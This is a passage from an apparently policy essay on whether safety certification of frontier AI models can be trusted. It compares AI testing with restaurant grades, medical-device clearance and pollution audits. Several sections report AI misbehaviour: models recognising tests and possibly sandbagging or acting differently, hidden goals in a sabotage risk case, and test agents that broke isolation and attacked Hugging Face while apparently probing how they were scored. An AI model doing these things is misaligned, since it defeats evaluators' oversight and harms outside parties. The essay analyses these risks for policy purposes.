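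The experiment is good evidence that a score from a single wording is unreliable. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because the 11 models tested were all much smaller than the leading models of the time, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). *Bounding the Black Box*, which shares an author with the study, nevertheless cites it as proof about "leading" models. Testers could improve on a single score fairly simply by trying many wordings and reporting the worst score along with the average.

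That improvement doesn't resolve the objection about theory, because nobody knows which other features of a request might matter. But a test can be useful without a theory. Depp points out in *Certified Uncertain* that drug trials provide useful evidence even when nobody fully understands how the drug works. He opposes government approval for AI, so he has no obvious reason to overstate the value of testing.

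Stanovsky and colleagues would rather regulate AI by application. High-risk uses such as medical diagnosis would need a human overseer and audits of the system's real output, while lower-risk uses such as summarising documents would need only warnings. This would work for the hospital that builds an appointment assistant on Tern, but it does little about a hacker who uses Tern at home without oversight.

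Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes saturation, when so many models score near the top that the scores no longer separate them, and contamination, when test questions appear in a model's training data. In either case, a regulator could approve a model based on a score that no longer means much. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review aimed partly at policymakers, notes that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several provisions and argues that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models. Hassabis's plan for secret tests that the reviewer keeps updating would help with both problems, but it would make the tests harder for outsiders to scrutinise.

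### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a car in a crash laboratory, may behave differently when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge which of 746 records of conversations and computer work came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers scored higher than that company's older ones.

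The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted. If a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, the result could be wrong in either direction. The model might behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation is real. On a capability test, it might cheat or deliberately underperform.

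Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model acted covertly. It also cites work on freely downloadable reasoning models, where similar changes had little effect on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. So a model that is good at spotting tests hasn't necessarily faked its results.

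Evaluators have nevertheless thrown out results over this. Anthropic declined to publish its full results for Haiku 4.5 on the three scenarios mentioned earlier, because the model often remarked that it was in a test and had probably noticed more often than it said. An outside evaluator later refused to assess another model's conduct for much the same reason, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. It is unclear what an approval regime should do in such a case. The model hasn't failed, but the evaluator has no basis for passing it, and most of the proposals from 2026 don't cover this.

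How often a model remarks that it is being tested is weak evidence of how often it notices. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found such remarks in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, Forkast reports. The newer model may have noticed tests less often, or it may have noticed as often and mentioned it less. Studies of models' internal activity suggest that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed detectably between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined. Anthropic also reported that its Mythos 5 model was often aware of being tested without saying so.

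Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute simulated research jobs inside an AI company to see whether models would sabotage safety research. The four models tested could not reliably distinguish the simulation from real use. In the later study by Li and colleagues, however, newer models were better at spotting tests. Researchers have also changed a model's internal activity so that it behaves during a test as it does with real users, but they showed this on a model they had trained to behave differently when tested. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside certifier may not have.

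Test recognition also undermines the rule of three, which assumes that the trials are a fair sample of later use. If Tern can tell trials from later use and behaves differently in them, a million clean trials may show only how it behaves in trials. In September 2026, OpenAI added a related caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the published account of that model's tests. The card says that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

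### Certifying what nobody can calculate

Some critics think these problems make certification pointless. Lyons (2026) makes this case in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Drawing on his colleague Bronwyn Howell, he argues that AI's dangers involve Knightian uncertainty rather than measurable risk, because a language model can receive an almost infinite range of requests. He says developers with full access to their models still can't stop them from stating falsehoods as fact, so it is hard to see how a government could certify one as safe. He grants that a certificate might reduce some risks, but thinks it would offer "at most a false sense of security".

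False statements are an odd example for Lyons to choose. Developers can't eliminate them, but they can count how often they occur on a given set of questions, so they are closer to a risk than to an uncertainty. His argument is much stronger for disasters that have never happened, where Carpenter and Ezell had the same concern. Lyons also argues that no government mandate was necessary in the case of Mythos, the Anthropic model whose ability to find software flaws was discovered in the company's own tests before release. He may be right, but the case also shows that testing before release can detect a serious danger in time for someone to act on it.

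Depp, who writes for the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, makes a more careful version of the objection. He agrees that tests uncover problems and wants more of them. But he argues that they can't prove the absence of problems, because no finite set of tests covers every future user, tool and software update. He borrows a maxim from the FDA's guidance on drug manufacturing, that quality can't be tested into a product and has to be built in. A clean sample from one batch of pills doesn't reveal every variation in ingredients or temperature, so manufacturers also have to control the production process.

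Depp is right about what tests can prove, and the rule of three quantifies the limit. But his argument goes too far if he means it to rule out approval. No finite test can show that an aircraft will never crash, and Depp himself says that clinical trials can't prove a drug safe for every patient. Regulators still approve both when they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The disagreement is about who should make that judgement for AI. Depp would leave it to developers, customers, insurers and courts, mostly because he expects regulators to serve established companies. That claim about incentives would need its own evidence. His point that models change is harder to answer, because a judgement about one version may not hold for the next.

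One way to make a decision on incomplete evidence is to write a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated conditions. Anthropic wrote something close to one for its Claude Opus 4.6 model, on the danger that the model might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its wishes. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* makes four main claims:

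1. Experience with earlier models, and the way Anthropic trains them, make it unlikely from the start that Opus 4.6 has dangerous hidden goals.
2. Tests, monitoring and studies of the model's internal workings found no evidence of such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that kind of examination.
4. It would have great difficulty carrying out an ambitious harmful plan anyway, because of limits on its planning and on its ability to reason in secret, together with the company's security and monitoring.

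Setting out the argument this way shows a reviewer which claims to challenge. The clean test results are weak evidence if Opus 4.6 could have hidden its goals, so a reviewer who worries that the model recognized the tests can challenge the claim that it couldn't. A company can also revise a safety case when the facts change. After developers disclosed several incidents from cyber tests in the summer of 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". But the company writes the argument and chooses most of the evidence, and there is no agreed number for "very unlikely".

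For narrow systems, a certifier may be able to do better. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes a statistical certificate and illustrates it with automatic braking. The tester takes a picture in which the system has correctly detected a pedestrian and makes many altered copies, adding glare, lens scratches or random noise. For each copy, the tester records how confident the system was in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If those scores form a bell curve, the tester can work out how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did in the sample. The method tries to improve on 3/n by using how close each trial came to failing, whereas the rule of three only counts failures. The tester then repeats the process for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

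The paper borrows its target from aviation, which allows safety-critical functions such as flight control one failure in a billion hours. By the paper's formula for the margin, keeping the sampling error below one in a billion with 99% confidence would take more than two billion billion pictures. The method came within 1% of exact answers on small networks of about 300 neurons. On language models with random typing errors added to the text, the scores often didn't form a bell curve, which voids the formal guarantee. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth in one exhaustive check. An error of that size is small enough for many purposes, but it is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

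The method also treats failures as accidents and does not cover deliberate attacks. The braking example is a proof of concept, and the procedure still needs to be tried on a real system. It could become a useful way to certify brakes, where failure has a clear definition and pedestrians aren't trying to fool the camera. Failure has no such clear definition for Tern, and some people do try to fool it.

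### Harm before release, and after it

A test at release also comes too late for harms that a model causes before then. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, using thousands of agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI said that the most capable model involved was an internal prototype it never intended to release. A rule requiring approval before release would therefore not have applied to it.

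The reporting rules might not have applied either. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, from The Next Web, reports that the EU's duty to report serious incidents begins when a model goes on the market. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a draft American bill from the same month would require reports of some serious incidents, but only those outside structured testing. The Next Web also reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw models getting onto the internet without permission, and that in June staff decided a further alert didn't justify stopping the tests. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour, though it acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

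OpenAI has since introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff start using it. This is a more useful point for a check, although the company runs the evaluation and can presumably change it. Some risk remains even with an earlier check, because testing a model means running it, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. The first tests of a new model would need strong isolation and live monitoring, whatever the legal rules on release.

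The evidence from a test becomes outdated after release. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often assess frontier models early, while many of the serious harms appear only once other companies have built the models into products and large numbers of people use them. A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. Suppose Saltmarsh tests Tern in March and correctly finds that it can't exploit software flaws. In September, a programmer publishes a free tool that lets Tern run its own code, look at the errors and try again, and with this tool Tern can exploit software flaws.

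Repeated testing is the usual answer. Depp wants developers to rerun their tests after every material change, and *Bounding the Black Box* would require a new certificate whenever a system changes materially or its owner uses it in a new setting. A rule triggered only by changes Saltmarsh makes to Tern would miss the programmer's tool, because Saltmarsh changed nothing. Testing on a fixed schedule, as in Anthropic's proposal for a risk report at least every six months, would catch it eventually, but the results could be up to six months out of date.

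Monitoring after release can show some of what a test before release cannot. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish between information about where companies have installed a model, how people use the resulting products, and what harm has followed. Developers publish little about installation and use, and the public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports. The lack of information also makes it hard to judge the tests themselves. IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, calls for organisations to compare predicted outcomes with actual ones. For frontier models, nobody outside the developers has enough data to do that properly.

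## How a pass changes the behaviour of those who rely on it

Even a weak test can keep some dangerous models off the market, but it may also create false assurance. People may trust the models that pass so much more that the safety gain disappears.

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and that, with no scheme in place, every model gets the same amount of use. Call that amount one unit of exposure, and assume a dangerous model does one unit of harm per unit of exposure. Expected harm per model is then 0.1. Now an authority tests every model and blocks those that fail. The test catches a share s of the dangerous models and passes all the safe ones. A pass multiplies exposure by k, because people use the model more or check its work less. Expected harm becomes

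0.1 × (1 − s) × k

This is more than 0.1, which means that the scheme has backfired, only if

k > 1/(1 − s)

| Share of dangerous models caught (s) | Dangerous models among those that pass | Scheme backfires if k exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.2% | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.2% | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 10 |

If the test catches 70% of dangerous models, people would have to more than triple their exposure before the scheme did more harm than good. If it catches 20%, an increase of just over a quarter would do so. These thresholds are the same whether one model in ten is dangerous or one in a thousand. False assurance is therefore mostly a problem of weak tests, which matters for frontier models because a pass is poor evidence about rare disasters.

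The calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to exposure, that a blocked model does no harm, and that the dangerous models that pass are no worse than the ones that fail. The last assumption is doubtful, since a model that can hide what it does is more likely to pass and probably more dangerous. The calculation also assumes that developers don't change their behaviour, and it leaves out benefits. If Tern, the fictional model from Saltmarsh, helps hospitals a great deal, wider use could be worth some extra harm, so a high k doesn't prove that anyone was misled. People can also be misled without the scheme increasing total harm. With s at 0.7, a buyer who thinks a pass rules out danger is wrong about 3% of the models that pass, but total harm has probably still fallen.

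Under voluntary certification, a smaller k is enough to increase total harm, because the certifier can't block models that fail. If those models stay on sale and people use them as much as before, any k above 1 increases total harm. If failing halves a model's use, a test that catches 20% still leads to more total harm once k exceeds about 1.13.

No one has a good estimate of s for frontier models, because that would require a count of the dangerous models that testers passed. The share of models that are dangerous is just as uncertain. Researchers can estimate k more closely by labelling a product and watching what people do.

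Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much an AI adviser should invest for them. One group got no information about quality checks, another read that TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had certified the adviser, and a third read that a mathematical proof had verified it. The groups invested averages of €51,673, €54,454 and €56,020, respectively. The certified group invested about 5% more than the group given no information, a k of about 1.05, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Based on the spread of the answers, the true k could be anywhere from roughly 0.9 to 1.2.

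This is somewhat reassuring, since even 1.2 is below the threshold for a test that catches only 20%. But the money was imaginary, and participants read a warning that the certificate didn't ensure the adviser worked correctly, which may have reduced the certificate's effect. The experiment also measured only how much people handed over, not how carefully they would have supervised the adviser afterwards. If a hospital stops having a receptionist confirm Tern's bookings because Tern has a certificate, exposure to its mistakes could rise by much more than 5%. Professional buyers can also rely heavily on a label, as investors did on credit ratings before 2008.

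Other experiments suggest that official approval matters more in medicine. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* found that regulatory approval was among the facts that most increased patients' trust in an AI heart device and their willingness to use it. But these were stated preferences, and *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a similar survey experiment, cautions that such answers might not match what people do. It adds that it is unclear how much patients will be told about AI in their care.

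More trust can help users as well as harm them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found in experiments that users with high trust in an AI assistant were more likely to accept its help when they shouldn't have, while users with low trust were more likely to reject help they should have taken. A pass could make users less likely to reject good help but more likely to accept bad help. The net effect depends on how good the certified product is.

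### Web seals and who applies for them

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of its kind. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million of the most popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. By these measures, 5.4% of sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

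Edelman attributes the gap to adverse selection. A site with a bad reputation, or none, has more to gain from a seal than a site people already trust. If the check is easy to pass, the bad sites apply in greater numbers and get through. Certified sites may also have tended to be more complicated, with more ways to fail, but the gap remained when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

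Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal should raise a rational visitor's confidence in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones had the TRUSTe seal, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less on seeing the seal.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it passed. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because TRUSTe may have improved the sites it certified and still ended up with a worse-than-average group. His comparison shows which sites had the seal but doesn't measure how certification changed them.

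The evidence that visitors relied on TRUSTe's seal is indirect. One property site reported more registrations after displaying it, though TRUSTe used that story in its marketing. Hundreds of firms renewed every year, which suggests the seal brought in customers, since the firms could easily have tested whether it did. Edelman also cites research on price-comparison sites, where merchants with seals could charge more without losing sales.

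Whether the seal misled visitors depends on what they thought it meant. TRUSTe had rules about disclosing how a site used personal data, but none about spyware or the volume of email. One certified site offered "free" gifts, and an email address entered there in a test received 485 messages a week. The site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it may have been within the rules, but visitors probably expected more from the seal. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor in which a seal for business and security practices raised shoppers' expectations of the products themselves. TRUSTe's own terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

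The BBBOnLine privacy seal, a stricter rival that required a detailed evaluation, did better. Only 3 of the 287 sites that had it (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although with so few sites the difference from other sites wasn't statistically significant. BBBOnLine had a backlog, issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

A mandatory scheme avoids this kind of adverse selection because developers can't choose whether to apply. Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and that under a voluntary scheme developers submit a fifth of the safe models and three-fifths of the dangerous ones. A test that catches 20% of dangerous models would certify 180 safe models and 48 dangerous ones, so 21% of certified models would be dangerous, compared with 7% of the rest. If every model had to take the same test, only 8% of those that passed would be dangerous.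 A better test can also solve the problem. If it caught 70% of dangerous models, 9% of certified models would be dangerous under the voluntary scheme, compared with 10% of the rest.

Restaurant hygiene grades are another example of voluntary labels attracting the wrong users. When Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to post their grades online, they did so for only 58% of inspections. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that, among A-grade restaurants, the better ones were less likely to post than the worse ones. They suggest that the best restaurants withheld their grades to signal confidence.

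It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to frontier models. Hassabis's proposed standards body would begin with voluntary reviews, but with only a handful of frontier developers, everyone would notice if one refused. Adverse selection seems a bigger danger for the thousands of companies that build products on those models.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The most famous evidence for public labels comes from Los Angeles County, where inspectors had visited restaurants for years but customers hadn't seen the results. In late 1997, a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display in their windows the grade from their latest hygiene inspection.

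Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurants' inspection scores rose by about 5% after hygiene grade cards were introduced. Customers also began to respond to hygiene. Before the cards, a restaurant's score made no difference to its revenue, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with admissions in the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive disorders.

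The hospital finding was especially important because grades might have improved only because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business. A fall in illness would show that kitchens were cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions later adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019).

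Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and added reports of illness from doctors and laboratories. The longer record showed a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California, which peaked around 1994 and was fading when restaurant grading began. The main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. In 1998, reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

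They then reran the original analysis as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the analysis still showed a fall in admissions about as large as the one in Los Angeles. When they corrected what they considered a flaw in the statistical model, the effect of grading disappeared.

In their reply, also called *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell relative to the rest of the state. They concede that the fall isn't significant when they compare Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the grades may have led restaurants in nearby counties to improve too. That is possible, but the outbreak seems a better explanation, because illness was already falling before 1998 and fell further in Orange County than in Los Angeles. Grading may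 still have affected health. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in the working paper behind their article that the improved methods aren't sensitive enough to detect even a substantial effect.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so the evidence that diners relied on the grades is unchanged, but the evidence that they were right to do so is much weaker. If inspectors did become more lenient, some of the extra 5% went to restaurants that were no cleaner than before.

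Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, tested whether people misread such labels. They asked 1,149 Californians how many of 100 San Francisco restaurants in each range of scores had a high-risk violation, and paid a bonus for accurate guesses. Participants greatly underestimated the danger at restaurants scoring between 71 and 85. More than 99% of inspected restaurants scored at least 71, so these scores are less impressive than they sound. Participants overestimated the danger at restaurants scoring above 95.

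The errors affected what people said they would pay. Kim and Martin estimate that participants, who typically spent about $21, would have offered an average of $2.87 less per meal if their beliefs had been accurate. This is the clearest evidence of false assurance from restaurants, though it comes from an online survey. It also suggests that people are most at risk of being misled about products that barely passed.

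### Medical devices cleared by resemblance

Regulators already allow many medical AI products onto the market. In the United States, most AI medical devices get there through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate, and does not have to prove that the device helps patients. The predicate may itself have qualified through its similarity to an older device. Software that looks for strokes on brain scans could therefore be three or four steps removed from any device tested on patients, and it is possible that no device in the chain was ever tested that way.

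Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices with FDA recall records. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

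Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The analysis didn't adjust for sales, so another explanation is that these companies' devices are in more hospitals, where more people can find faults.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar list of 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap is much smaller after adjusting for other features of the devices. For a typical device, the model predicts a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both figures is far larger than the difference between them. The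 link between missing evidence and recalls is plausible, but weaker than it appears from the raw percentages.

A clinical study may not establish much about patients' health, either. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) found registered trials for only 34 of the devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Most of those trials measured accuracy, and only three had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival. The search relied on trial numbers in the FDA's public summaries, so it probably missed some trials, though probably not hundreds.

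Hospitals and patients rely on clearance, if only because they can't legally buy most of these devices without it. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that insurers also pay for cleared devices without asking for evidence of better outcomes, that investors treat clearance as a milestone, and that other countries use it as a reason to admit a device. These groups may still understand what clearance means. An insurer, for example, may know that a device was cleared because it resembles an earlier product. There is little direct evidence on whether doctors know this.

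Recalls show that someone found a fault, but they can't show whether clearance made people careless. There are also no similar devices on sale without clearance for comparison. But one of Ren and colleagues' results points towards over-reliance. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reports of problems in how people used them. Such problems may arise when a hospital uses a device in circumstances that differ from those of its tests, which is more likely if the buyer reads clearance as a general endorsement.

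### Stating the scope, setting an expiry date and grading the result

The simplest remedy is to print the limits of the certificate on the label. Tern's might read, "Tested for help with cyberattacks, in English, in March. Not tested as a medical adviser." This would help a careful buyer, but its effect on everyone else is doubtful.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. One group's banner also said that this behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Both warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. But people who saw a warning were about as convinced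 that they were in the right, and about as unwilling to make amends, as people who saw none. The experiment couldn't rule out a small benefit.

Flattery may be unusually hard to resist, and people can heed a warning about scope more easily than one about their own judgement. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a disclaimer that changes people's opinions will also change their behaviour. Kim and Martin closed a little under a third of the $2.87 gap with explanations that showed people how common each range of scores was, with or without a description of what the scores meant. A firmer approach would be to limit the product to what has been tested, for example by having Saltmarsh switch off Tern's medical functions until someone has tested them.

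An expiry date limits how long people can rely on an outdated or mistaken pass. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This would give companies a stronger reason to finish follow-up studies, which drug makers often promise but don't complete. The right time limit would be hard to choose, though. With a one-year limit, 43% of the recalls in their study would have come before the first renewal, too soon for it to help. Renewal might have caught some of the faults behind the rest earlier. Frontier models change faster than medical devices and might need much shorter limits. A regulator would also have to be willing to let a certificate lapse when thousands of businesses depend on the product.

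Graded results would let people distinguish a narrow pass from a comfortable one, so that a barely adequate model doesn't get the same increase in exposure as an excellent one. The San Francisco survey shows the weakness of this idea, because people judged low scores too generously. Making bad results more prominent seems to help. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when Yelp showed San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. An alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to get another.

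More detail also has drawbacks. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), some people worried that technical measures on AI labels would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. Grades also require consistent measurement. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections, concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much for its grades to be reliable. Safety tests of frontier models have a similar problem, because rewording a request can change a score by several points. If the gap between a B and a C is smaller than that, a model's grade may depend more on the test's wording than on the model's safety.

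## Who does the certifying and who pays

A grade also depends on who awards it. Suppose Saltmarsh, the fictional developer, needs a certificate for Tern and can choose between an evaluator known for finding problems and one known for finishing quickly. Saltmarsh will pay the evaluator it picks, and it will need another certificate for its next model. Even without bribery, the strict evaluator may lose work to the lenient one.

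Most outside checks involve this conflict of interest. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write that in every market they know of, the audited firm hires its auditor directly. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, an evaluator of frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

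### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether better rules can keep auditors honest comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor that the plant hired and paid. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

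Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
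4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the back-checkers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with 19% of the back-checkers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the law.

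The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement came mainly from the incentives, not from attracting better auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. A few very dirty plants under the old system contributed to that gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The worst polluters probably responded most because the regulator was most likely to act on honest reports about them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution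 was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

The researchers introduced most of the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the effect could weaken over time, for instance if back-checkers colluded with auditors. The results persuaded Gujarat to adopt random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that gives neither the auditors nor the regulator any choice in the assignments, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

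Random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy for AI, but back-checks would be harder. Anyone with the right equipment can measure the smoke from the same chimney again and expect a similar result. A second evaluator who repeated the tests on Tern could catch invented or careless results, but not a rare danger that the tests themselves miss. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman that might help, in which the person in charge secretly changes what the monitor is meant to observe and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could do this by giving evaluators a model with a deliberately planted hidden flaw. This would test their skill as well as their honesty, but only for the kinds of flaw that people think to plant.

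### Credit ratings and breast implants

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how a bank could go to a more lenient agency if an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

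A credit rating was an opinion about whether investors would get their money back. In 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, noted that the agencies had no duty to check that the borrowers existed or earned what they claimed. The 2006 law that put the agencies under the SEC's supervision also barred the SEC from regulating how they arrived at their ratings.

Bad forecasts of house prices could explain much of this without any dishonesty, but Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the conflict of interest mattered. Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged mortgage-based securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that bond issuers paid with one that investors paid. The two agencies' ratings differed most where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business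 at stake.

The other failure involved the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, which was acting as a European notified body, the kind of private assessor that the EU's AI Act also uses. TÜV Rheinland had certified the quality system and reviewed the design documents of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants before French authorities halted sales in 2010.

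In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Court of Justice recorded that TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to investigate once it had evidence of a problem. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU rules now require surprise inspections of device makers at least once every five years.

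PIP deceived its certifier, so an assessor with no financial interest might also have missed the fraud if it had followed the same procedure. But a paid assessor has little reason to do more than the procedure requires. Saltmarsh could likewise give an evaluator a cautious version of Tern and sell a different one, and an evaluator who read only the company's documents would never know. The equivalent of a surprise inspection would be an unannounced test of the version customers use.

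### Regulatory markets and independent verification organizations

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a way to make private certifiers compete without losing public control. Their 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" works roughly like this:

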